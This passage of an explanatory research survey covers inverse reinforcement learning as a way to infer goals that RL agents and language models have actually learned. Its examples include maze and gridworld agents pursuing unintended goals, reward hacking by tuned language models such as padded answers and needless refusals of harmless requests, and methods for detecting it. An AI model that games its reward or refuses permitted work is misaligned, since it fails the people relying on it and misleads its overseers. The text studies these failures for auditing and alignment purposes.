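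Langosco and colleagues' test with a permeable wall helps distinguish an agent that wants to reach the wall from one that always moves right. If the first would walk through the wall with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.9, the 114 cases in which the agent walked through, counted as one decision each, give 146 nats of evidence for "always moves right" over "wants to reach the wall". But an agent that wanted to reach the far edge of the map would also walk through the wall. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about these experiments, suggests levels in which the agent doesn't start at the left edge or the end isn't at the right.

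The post also lists candidate goals for Monster Gridworld, an environment in which Shah and colleagues' agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. Three candidates would have worked about equally well in training:

- Always gather both apples and shields.
- Gather apples, but take shields only as long as there are monsters around.
- Take five shields first, and gather only apples after that.

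Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and another on 200-step episodes. In long test episodes, the first group kept collecting extra shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Once the monsters were gone, the second group collected shields only about as often as a random agent would.

Shah and colleagues think the first group's goal lies between always wanting shields and wanting them only when monsters are present. None of the three candidate goals matches this. An analyst could instead infer a number for how much the agents value a shield when no monsters are left. The second group could then be used to check that the method gives a value near zero for agents that don't want shields.

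The diagnostic can also fail when pursuing the wrong goal barely reduces the reward from the intended one. In the keys-and-chests mazes, a 20-step detour for a useless key delays the remaining reward, reducing its value by only 2%. If that reward has a value of 1 and β is 5, an agent that only wanted to open chests would still make the detour with probability 0.475. The choice would reveal more about the agent's goal if the detour were longer or if a door closed while the agent was fetching the key.

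### What researchers have tried

Nobody appears to have published the complete procedure, with rewards fitted in both training and changed levels, for a network known to have learned the wrong goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study. It examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

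They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They then used logistic regression to predict from three distances whether it would do so:

- The straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese.
- The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.
- The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

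The predictions were right for 82.4% of the mazes held out from fitting, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. In some mazes, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

An observer who assumed a single goal would miss this. Suppose the observer considers only "cheese" and "corner", assumes a reliability of 0.9, and counts every maze where the network missed the cheese as a choice of the corner. The cheese then leads by about 2,100 mazes, which gives more than 4,600 nats of evidence in its favour. The observer would be practically certain that the goal was the cheese, even though the network missed it in more than a quarter of the mazes.

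Assigning a reward to each of the two places would explain the network's choices better, because a planner that discounts future reward would pick the cheese when it was only a few steps away. But straight-line distance to the cheese still predicted the network's choice after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. An efficient planner would ignore straight-line distance because it has to walk around the walls. The network therefore seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks, and the usual rationality models would treat that response as random error.

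Brown and Young's study of choices between objects covers part of the third step by fitting scores to behaviour in new mazes, but it doesn't infer a reward from single moves. These studies show that agents with unintended goals often behave predictably enough for a diagnostic to work, but not how often IRL would identify the right goal.

### When incompetence looks like a new goal

An agent that fails in a changed level may have the same goal as before but be unable to achieve it. A CoinRun network might pursue coins but recognize them only next to a wall, or it might never have learned the jump needed to reach a high ledge. If it then falls back on its most common action in training, it will mostly move right, like an agent with a different goal.

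Suppose such a network moves right in 70 of 100 decisive steps. With the same likelihoods as before, those 70 steps add about 90 nats for "reach the end wall" and the other 30 subtract about 60. The total, about 29 nats before rounding, gives odds of about 5 trillion to 1 in favor of "reach the end wall", even though the network doesn't have that goal.

The fourth step of the diagnostic can reveal this error. With a reliability of 0.9, the winning goal has an average log-likelihood of −0.76 per step, worse than the −0.69 of a coin flip. If the analyst fits the reliability instead, the best value is 0.7, well below the 0.9 the agent showed in training. The MEG score of MacDermott and colleagues fits the reliability automatically. The network would score 0.08 per step for the wall, compared with 0.37 for an agent that moved right 90% of the time.

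Reliability can also drop because the true goal is missing from the list, so a drop doesn't identify the cause. A high score isn't conclusive either. If the network moved right 90% of the time whenever it failed to recognize a coin, no calculation based on those levels could distinguish that failure from a preference for moving right. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators that don't fit the assumed model, but with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. That error could be large for a network that performs poorly in a new level.

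The analyst therefore needs separate evidence that the agent could have achieved the intended goal:

- **Make the goals equally hard to reach.** If the coin needs no jump that the route to the wall doesn't also need, a lack of jumping skill can't explain why the agent passes it.
- **Vary the situation without changing the task.** In Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. They tested it with one to ten trees and scaled its return so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 a policy that chops as fast as possible. Late in training, it scored near zero with up to six trees and much higher with seven or more. It could clearly chop trees, so its low scores look like restraint.
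- **Compare the agent with a random policy.** Aimless behaviour should score about as well as random moves. The agent with the misleading partner scored far worse, which is hard to explain as mere confusion.
- **Retrain the agent briefly.** If it soon learns to collect coins in the changed levels, much faster than a new network would, it probably had most of the necessary skills already. The retraining may also change its goal, so the analyst should infer the goal from its behaviour beforehand.

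*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Making that model more accurate should reduce failures caused by incompetence, but if the agent plans for the wrong reward, it could also help the agent pursue that reward more effectively.

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in their network that tracked the cheese's position. Each channel is a group of internal signals arranged like a map. In 200 mazes, they replaced the signals in these 11 channels with ones recorded from another maze. The network's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore detects the cheese and uses its position, so its trips to the corner are less likely to come from a failure to recognize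 the cheese.

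## Language models trained on a known reward

Developers often fine-tune a language model on a reward that a program can calculate for any text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict which ones people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score higher. An experimenter can fine-tune a language model on the scores from an existing reward model or a classifier that detects toxic language, then check whether IRL recovers those scores from the tuned model's responses.

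Text also simplifies the inference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The transitions are known exactly, so only the reward has to be inferred. Most studies treat the whole response as a single action, so there are no later rewards to discount. The experimenter also has a copy of the model from before it was trained on the reward, whereas a maze network trained from scratch has no such reference.

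### The reward in the ratio of two models

A model that maximized its score alone could collapse onto a few strange responses that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the one they started from. For a prompt x, the objective is

Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) − λ Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where y is a response, π is the tuned model, π₀ is the reference model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the reference. Most papers write the penalty as β, but it works in the opposite direction to an inverse temperature, since a larger penalty makes the model respond less to the reward.

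The best policy follows from the same argument as for an entropy bonus. At the optimum, raising the probability of any response changes the objective at the same rate, R(x, y) − λ(log(π/π₀) + 1), so log(π/π₀) equals R/λ plus a constant. This gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, this would be the Boltzmann formula. Solving for the reward gives

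R(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities determines the reward up to a constant per prompt. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this constant is the only ambiguity left. For example, if the reward model scored every response to rude prompts two points lower, the tuned model would behave the same way. An observer who doesn't know λ can't determine the scale of the reward either.

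Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 0 and 1, and λ is 0.5.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 |
| Probability before tuning | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability after tuning | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Log of the ratio | −0.82 | 1.18 |
| λ times the log-ratio | −0.41 | 0.59 |

The last row is 0.41 below the true reward for both answers, so its two values differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do. An observer who ignored the reference model and applied the Boltzmann formula to the tuned probabilities would estimate the difference as 0.31. If B's reward were 0.5, the tuned model would choose A 60% of the time, and this observer would wrongly rank A above B.

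### How real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible policy, and real training only moves towards it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned their smaller model for just 600 steps. If training in the example stopped when the model was choosing B half the time, the log-ratios would give a reward difference of 0.69 between the answers instead of 1. Training on some prompts also changes the model's responses to others, because one network answers them all, and an observer would mistake these side effects for reward.

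The penalty may also change during training. In some training runs, Beigi and colleagues started with λ = 0.1 and adjusted it to keep the divergence near a target, so no single λ describes the whole run. They added an entropy bonus of 0.01 as well. With a bonus of size c, the log-ratio at the optimum becomes (R − c log π₀)/(λ + c) plus a constant, so responses that were unlikely under the reference model appear to have extra reward.

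Developers also restrict which responses the model tries. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) sampled only from the more probable tokens at each step and stopped after about 20 tokens. Responses outside these limits never received a score, so their log-ratios can only reflect side effects of training.

An experimenter could measure all these departures by taking many responses to the same prompt, calculating each one's log-ratio from the two models' token probabilities, and plotting it against the known reward. The formula predicts a straight line with slope 1/λ. None of the main studies appears to report this test. They infer the reward from samples of text instead.

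### Comparisons between two models

Most of them rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This is a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher-reward option is 0.73, and if they differ by 2, it is 0.88.

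When the demonstrator is a tuned model, there is no judge to compare responses, so the researchers sample one response from the tuned model and one from the reference model, and count the tuned model's response as preferred. For an ideally tuned model, these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the rewards divided by λ. To see why, suppose an observer sees the two responses without knowing which model wrote which. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the tuned model wrote y₁ are π(y₁)π₀(y₂) to π(y₂)π₀(y₁). Substituting the formula for π cancels Z and the reference probabilities, which leaves the Bradley-Terry odds, exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/λ).

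In the example, if the observer sees one A and one B, the probability that the tuned model wrote the B is 0.65 × 0.80 / (0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20), or 0.88. The formula gives the same number, σ(2). A classifier trained to identify which model wrote each response therefore learns the reward, much as the discriminator does in adversarial IRL.

This requires labeling each response only with the name of the model that wrote it. If researchers also sort the responses by toxicity, they give the method information about the reward it is supposed to infer.

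### One early attempt and four later studies

In an early attempt, *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) trained a network to summarize news articles, with a reward based on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. They then applied adversarial IRL to the network, which produced an inferred reward and an imitator trained on it. The imitator's ROUGE-1 score was only 14.21, compared with 42.80 for the original network. The inferred reward couldn't have matched ROUGE, because it scored the network's steps without access to the human summary. Xie and colleagues mainly used the inferred reward to describe the network's choice of words, and found that it was more closely related to how often a word appeared than to the word's length or part of speech.

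The four later studies all used a tuned model and its reference model. Three of them, including *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), come from overlapping groups of researchers.

| Study | Models | Known reward | Data for the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | 1,500 sentences |
| Patel and colleagues | Four models, 135 to 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | 20,000 pairs per model family |
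| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Toxicity classifier, and a helpfulness reward model for two of the models | Pairs, in five equal rounds |
| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Five reward models | 50,000 comparisons, each with one tuned response and four reference responses |

Joselowitz and colleagues used max-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the preferred response clearly higher than the other. They froze the language model and trained only one linear layer on top of it. Patel and colleagues added a correction that learns only from failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The correction uses a larger margin for these pairs. It first treats 20% of the pairs as failures and reduces that share to zero over 100 rounds. Another version identifies failures with toxicity labels. Patel and colleagues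 also tested both versions with a maximum entropy objective, which for two responses amounts to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Pairs that contain the answer

Joselowitz and colleagues' main experiment gave the inference method the most information about the reward it was supposed to recover. Each round of inference used 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a labelled dataset. The toxic sentences apparently represented the model before tuning, and the non-toxic ones the model after it. If so, the method learned toxicity from the labels and would have found the same reward without a tuned model. Training the same layer on the labels alone would be a useful control.

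They also ran a smaller demonstration where a model completed sentences with an adjective. Before tuning, it produced 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 that were on neither list. After tuning, it produced 499 non-toxic ones and no toxic ones. But the researchers used only the toxic completions from before tuning and the non-toxic ones from after it, which made the contrast between the two sets much greater than the actual change in the model.

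Joselowitz and colleagues' results with badly tuned models are more informative. Tuning had hardly changed the toxicity of these models' text. The reward inferred from the smaller model detected none of the toxic test sentences, and the one from the larger model detected 16 to 20%. They reasonably treat this as a sign of poor RLHF. The inference failed when scored against the training reward, but these models hadn't learned to avoid toxic language, so a method that recovers learned goals shouldn't infer that they had.

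Patel and colleagues' main method requires only a record of which model wrote each response. However, they chose prompts with high toxicity scores so that the two models' responses would differ in toxicity. In a separate test, they varied the share of pairs in which the tuned model had replaced a toxic response with a non-toxic one. With few such pairs, every method did worse, and the failure-aware method could do slightly worse than the standard ones. An auditor who didn't already suspect that the training concerned toxicity might not choose prompts that reveal it.

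Bou and colleagues labelled responses in the same way and also took their prompts from a dataset built to study toxicity. Beigi and colleagues' comparisons probably revealed the least about the reward, because they covered several broad reward models and needed no quality labels.

### Accuracy in classifying responses

Joselowitz and colleagues report that the inferred rewards correctly classified 84.2% of held-out sentences for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. In their error analysis, however, the smaller model's reward detected only 50% of toxic sentences while accepting 99.2% of non-toxic ones. Those rates would give an accuracy of about 75% on a test set with equal numbers of each, so the 84.2% figure is doubtful.

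Patel and colleagues' failure-aware method was right on 82.5% of 10,000 comments outside the training data, compared with 77.0% for the standard method. Only the failure-aware method was right on 1,001 of the comments, and only the standard method was right on 457.

Bou and colleagues tested pairs and single responses separately. The table gives their results for two sizes of Llama model. AUROC is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a random good response above a random bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

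| Measure | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUROC on single responses | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The toxicity reward was easier to recover with the larger model, but the helpfulness reward was barely easier. Helpfulness is probably harder to express as a weighted sum of fixed features.

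The accuracy on pairs is hard to interpret without knowing the true reward's accuracy on the same pairs. A pair counts as correct if the inferred reward is higher for the tuned model's response, but the tuned model doesn't always write the better one. In the two-answer example, the true reward would be right on only 88% of the pairs with different answers. If both models respond harmlessly to most prompts, the highest possible accuracy could be much lower.

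Accurate classification also doesn't fully identify the reward. Classification requires only a threshold between toxic and non-toxic text, so two rewards can produce the same labels but score the same toxic response differently. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards for the smaller model that classified text about equally well but gave very different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

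### Agreement with the known scores

Patel and colleagues compared the scores themselves, using a STARC distance that ignores differences in scale and constant shifts. Lower distances are better.

| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures found from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
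| Max-margin, failures found from margins | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The two versions with the best classification scores were the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels had the smallest distance, but in their figures it did not. If the scores were normally distributed, the smallest distance would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80 with the true reward, and the distance in the last row to about 0.66. So only the versions that used toxicity labels improved reward recovery.

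Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring a larger margin on failures shrinks the set of possible rewards. In the max-margin version, however, every ranking of responses that was possible before is still possible. Any linear reward that satisfies the original margins will also satisfy the larger ones after multiplication by a big enough number, and multiplication doesn't change how the reward ranks responses.

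Beigi and colleagues have the strongest results on agreement. They trained a separate network of 98 million parameters to pick out the tuned model's response from five candidates, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to five. The table compares the network's scores with those of the reward model used to train the tuned model.

| Reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap in the top 10% of responses |
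|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

They claim in their introduction that every reward model reaches a correlation of at least 0.89, but only one of the five does. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.89 with 50,000, with little improvement beyond that.

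Part of these high correlations could come from the difference in average reward between the two models. In one of the experiments, the tuned model's responses had an average true reward of 4.55 and the reference model's had 2.15. Suppose the rewards varied around each average with a standard deviation of 1. In an equal mixture of responses from both models, a score based only on which model wrote each response would have a correlation of 0.77 with the true reward. Comparing several responses by the same model to the same prompt would be a stricter test and would also remove the unknown constant for each prompt.

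### Uncertainty about the inferred reward

All of these methods return a single reward, apart from the one by Bou and colleagues, which is a form of Bayesian IRL. It describes each response o by a list of features φ(o), obtained by averaging the language model's internal activations, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(o). The calculation has three parts:

1. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance for all weights.
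2. The likelihood of each pair is σ(α θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))), where o⁺ is the tuned model's response, o⁻ is the reference model's, and α is a fixed inverse temperature.
3. A variational method approximates the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity as the logarithm of the product of the weights' variances. For the smaller Llama model, this was −196 with a single round and −897 after five, although accuracy on pairs was almost the same (0.760 and 0.752).

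They interpret the difference as evidence that sequential updating removes ambiguity. However, exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the observer processes the same data in one batch or in five. If both versions used the same pairs, the extra certainty must come from the approximation, which also had five times as many optimization steps. If the single round used fewer pairs, more data explains some of the difference. A narrower posterior also isn't necessarily closer to the true reward.

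The predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated. For toxicity, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on pairs was about 0.04 for both Llama models. This shows that the method predicted fairly accurately how often it would identify the tuned model's response, but it doesn't show whether the posterior contained the true reward. Since the true reward is known here, a researcher could check this by measuring how often its scores, after rescaling, fall within the posterior's 90% intervals.

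Bou and colleagues also added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The variance of the inferred reward separated the affected responses from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's score. They found that this variance correlated at 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data, which makes it useful for detecting unfamiliar text. But the correlation follows almost directly from the method. Because each weight has its own normal distribution, the variance is a weighted sum of the squared features, so it grows with distance from the average response whether or not the inferred reward is wrong there.

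### Behaviour after retraining

All four studies retrained the reference model on the inferred reward and compared the result with a model trained on the true reward. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses in two of the studies.

| Model and inferred reward | Before tuning | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, max-margin | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
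| Pythia, 410 million parameters, max-margin | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters, failure-aware | – | about 4% | about 6% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters, standard IRL | – | about 4% | about 9% |

The first two rows come from Joselowitz and colleagues. In the second row, the inferred reward matched the true one almost exactly, but training on the true reward had barely reduced toxicity, so the match is weak evidence. The last two rows, from Patel and colleagues, show a clearer benefit from concentrating on failures.

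Retraining can reveal faults that classification misses. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as one trained on the true reward. The first-round failures resemble those McKinney and colleagues found with frozen rewards, and they are a better reason to run the later rounds than the narrower posterior is.

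Beigi and colleagues compared retraining on the inferred reward with two ways of copying the tuned model: supervised learning on its responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward network. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those of the original tuned model.

| Model | Average true reward | Wins against the original |
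|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Supervised copying | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original tuned model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The inferred reward recovered about 94% of the original improvement. DPO did slightly better, so a model can learn to behave like the original without a separate reward, just as GAIL could imitate an expert without one. But DPO uses the log-ratio of two models as an implicit reward, so its success is consistent with the formula.

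A harder test would use the inferred reward to train a different language model, or to train the same model on a different kind of prompt. A reward that relied on incidental features of one model's writing could pass the tests above but fail this one.

### Finding reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the responses, for example by making them longer. A language model that does this may have learned its training reward very well. The fault is that the reward model doesn't measure exactly what people want, and an accurate inference of the language model's goal should include that fault.

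Beigi and colleagues looked for such faults with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations inside the inferred reward network as a small number of active features. The reward is a weighted sum of those activations, so they could divide it into a contribution from each feature. They then collected hacked responses and flagged every feature whose average contribution to them was positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

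For long answers, they flagged 22 features, which they labelled with help from GPT-4o. Eight were for wordy elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padded lists. The table gives the AUROC for separating hacked responses from others using the total contribution of the flagged features.

| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | Score from the training reward | Simple rule |
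|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an imperfect copy of a known reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Overlong answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. These changes suggest that the flagged features influenced the model's behaviour.

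But the comparison in the table gives the new method an advantage, because it used labelled examples of hacking and the alternatives apparently didn't. Comparing it with a plain classifier trained on the same examples would show how much the inferred reward contributes. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 labelled examples are enough, but acknowledge that this requires some prior knowledge of what the hacking looks like.

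## Language-model agents in controlled tasks

A language model can also receive its goal in the prompt, for example as an instruction to reach a square marked G in as few steps as possible. There is then no training reward specific to that task to recover. The instruction is the obvious first guess at the agent's goal, but the agent may follow it only partly or respond to something else in the scene. Small text mazes are useful for testing this because a program can calculate the best moves from every square.

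### Following an instruction through a maze

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly released OpenAI model, text-based mazes to solve. At each step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned briefly and chose one of four moves. The researchers made ten mazes for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times in each maze. They then compared its moves with the shortest routes found by a planner.

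The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in mazes of 49 squares to 78.7% in mazes of 225. It was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. These results are consistent with an agent that is trying to reach the goal but often can't work out the route.

When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Because the agent needed the key, those runs can't show whether it values keys for their own sake. Arghal and colleagues therefore removed the door. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

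In another maze with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. The results don't include how often it took the same route when the key was absent, so part of this preference could be a habit of moving in one direction. The agent succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who considered only the goal "reach G" would have to treat any detour to a key as random error.

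### Inferring values from activations

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to the same language model. They used a single 9 × 9 layout with a key, a locked door and a goal. A state consists of the agent's square, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. The data came from 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. They studied both the move the model chose after reasoning and the move it gave when forced to answer without reasoning.

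Their method gives each state a value g(s) = θ · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of the network's internal activations, averaged over its visits to the state, and θ is a list of weights. An action's value is that of the state it leads to, and the Boltzmann formula converts these values into action probabilities. The researchers set β to 1 and fitted θ to the model's actions, separately for moves made with and without reasoning.

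The formula covers only the agent's next step, so g has to include everything the agent expects to gain later. The formula can still describe a perfect planner. If g decreases steadily as the number of steps left to the goal increases, the best move always leads to the next state with the highest value of g.

In states left out of the fitting, the method correctly predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly, because the moves made without reasoning were much more unevenly distributed. That unevenness also makes 25% too low a baseline. If 40% of the moves made without reasoning were to the right, always predicting "right" would be more accurate than the method's 29.2%.

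The 45.2% is also low compared with what an observer could predict from the prompt. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes with a door, the agent made optimal moves 98.7% of the time. Even if every state had two equally good moves, an observer who picked one of them at random would match such an agent's choice about 49% of the time, and more often with fewer ties. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different mazes, but it suggests that a low score for the fitted values doesn't necessarily mean the goal is weak.

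### Replacing the agent with a planner

As a control, Okcu and colleagues kept the activations and the formula but fitted the values to a planner's optimal moves. The planner was much easier to predict. They give figures for this comparison in a separate four-room environment.

| Moves used to fit and test the values | Exact move predicted | Predicted move was optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's | 45.4% | 36.9% |
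| Planner's | 96.0% | 99.2% |

The same class of model fits a planner well but the agent poorly. The formula can therefore represent goal-directed behaviour in this environment, and the activations contain enough information to rank the moves correctly. So a general failure of the formula or the activations can't explain the poor fit to the agent.

However, the control changes two things at once, because a planner's moves are both better and more consistent than the language model's. The language model's answers are randomly sampled, so it may act differently on two visits to the same state. It may also choose either of two equally short routes, whereas the researchers used only one optimal move per state as the planner's answer. These ties can't explain the whole difference, because the last column counts any optimal move as correct. If both columns cover the same test cases, the agent must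 have made a non-optimal move in at least 8.5% of them, the gap between its two scores.

Features that work for the planner may also be unsuitable for the agent. Each state has 8,640 activations, far more than there are states in the main maze, so the method can assign almost any values to the states used for fitting. Its predictions for other states depend on whether states with similar activations also have similar values. This may hold for values that reflect distance to the goal but not for values that reflect the agent's peculiar habits.

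Some habits don't fit the formula. In a corridor, an agent can stay where it is by bumping into a wall. Suppose it prefers stepping from the first square to the second over staying put, and once there, prefers stepping back over staying put. Each square would have to be worth more than the other, so no set of values predicts both preferences.

### The belief-action gap and the test of β

Okcu and colleagues used the inferred values to measure how well the agent's actions match its beliefs. They estimated these beliefs with probes, small classifiers that predict the agent's state from the network's activations. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value between the best move given that belief and the move the agent chose.

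In a constructed example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so the gap for an agent that moves right is 1.48. If the agent learned its exact state before choosing, it could expect 5.34. The value of that information is 1.39, the difference between 5.34 and the 3.95 expected from moving up.

Across all decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. The actions matched the beliefs estimated by the probes better, even though those estimates became less certain. But the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the values were fitted separately for each condition, which puts the two gaps on different scales. Values that predict only 29.2% of moves are also a weak basis for calculating how much the agent loses by a move.

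The researchers repeated the analysis with several values of β, and each time the gap fell and the uncertainty rose. Varying β is a weak test of the rationality model because larger weights in θ can compensate for a smaller β. Only the penalty on large weights and the limited amount of fitting prevent them from compensating exactly. A stronger test would change the form of the model, for example by adding a preference for one direction or letting the agent look several steps ahead.

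Okcu and colleagues call what they recovered an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function. They say that only the ranking of the moves is meaningful, not the value of a particular square.

### Weak goals, a wrong formula or poor features

A low score could mean that the agent has only a weak goal, that the formula misdescribes how the agent acts on its goal, or that the features leave out something the agent responds to. An observer needs to know how predictable the agent is before choosing between these explanations.

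*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), a study of economic models, makes the same point about human behaviour. It defines completeness as a model's reduction in error over a naive baseline, divided by the largest reduction possible. An accuracy of 45.2% means an error rate of 54.8%, which is 20.2 points below the 75% error rate of guessing. If the agent's randomness made even the best possible predictor wrong half the time, the largest possible reduction would be 25 points, and completeness would be 20.2/25, or 81%. If the agent always made the same move in the same state, the best possible predictor would make no errors, and completeness would be 20.2/75, or 27%.

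Okcu and colleagues' data could provide a rough estimate of this limit. The 3,194 decisions and 142 states give an average of at least 22 decisions per state. An observer could find the most common move in half the visits to each state, then count how often it occurs in the other half. A flexible predictor can also be used to estimate the limit. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses one to find where human behaviour has structure that an interpretable theory misses.

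Further controls would help to separate the explanations:

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fit the values to a planner | Whether the formula and features can represent the goal |
| Fit them to a planner that errs and breaks ties as randomly as the agent | How much randomness alone lowers the score |
| Train a flexible predictor on the same features | Whether the formula misses a pattern that the features contain |
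| Replace the activations with the true positions and distances | Whether the activations are poor features |
| Change the goal in the prompt | Whether the agent's behaviour and inferred values follow the goal |

Okcu and colleagues ran only the first of these controls. The second would be the most useful to add. If a randomly erring planner also scored about 45%, the agent's score would not be evidence against the formula or the features. If the planner scored much higher, the agent would be departing from it systematically. The last control is the most direct test of a weak goal, provided the agent can reach both goals.

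Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the agent's moves from its activations in mazes of several sizes, which provides a rough version of the third control. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after reasoning. The activations therefore seem to contain more information about the next move than the value model used. But activations recorded just before the answer may already encode the chosen move, so a decoder can predict the move without showing why the agent chose it.

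### Beliefs and reasoning that the state leaves out

The formula could be missing the agent's false beliefs about the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the network's activations. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions tended to be close but not exact. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

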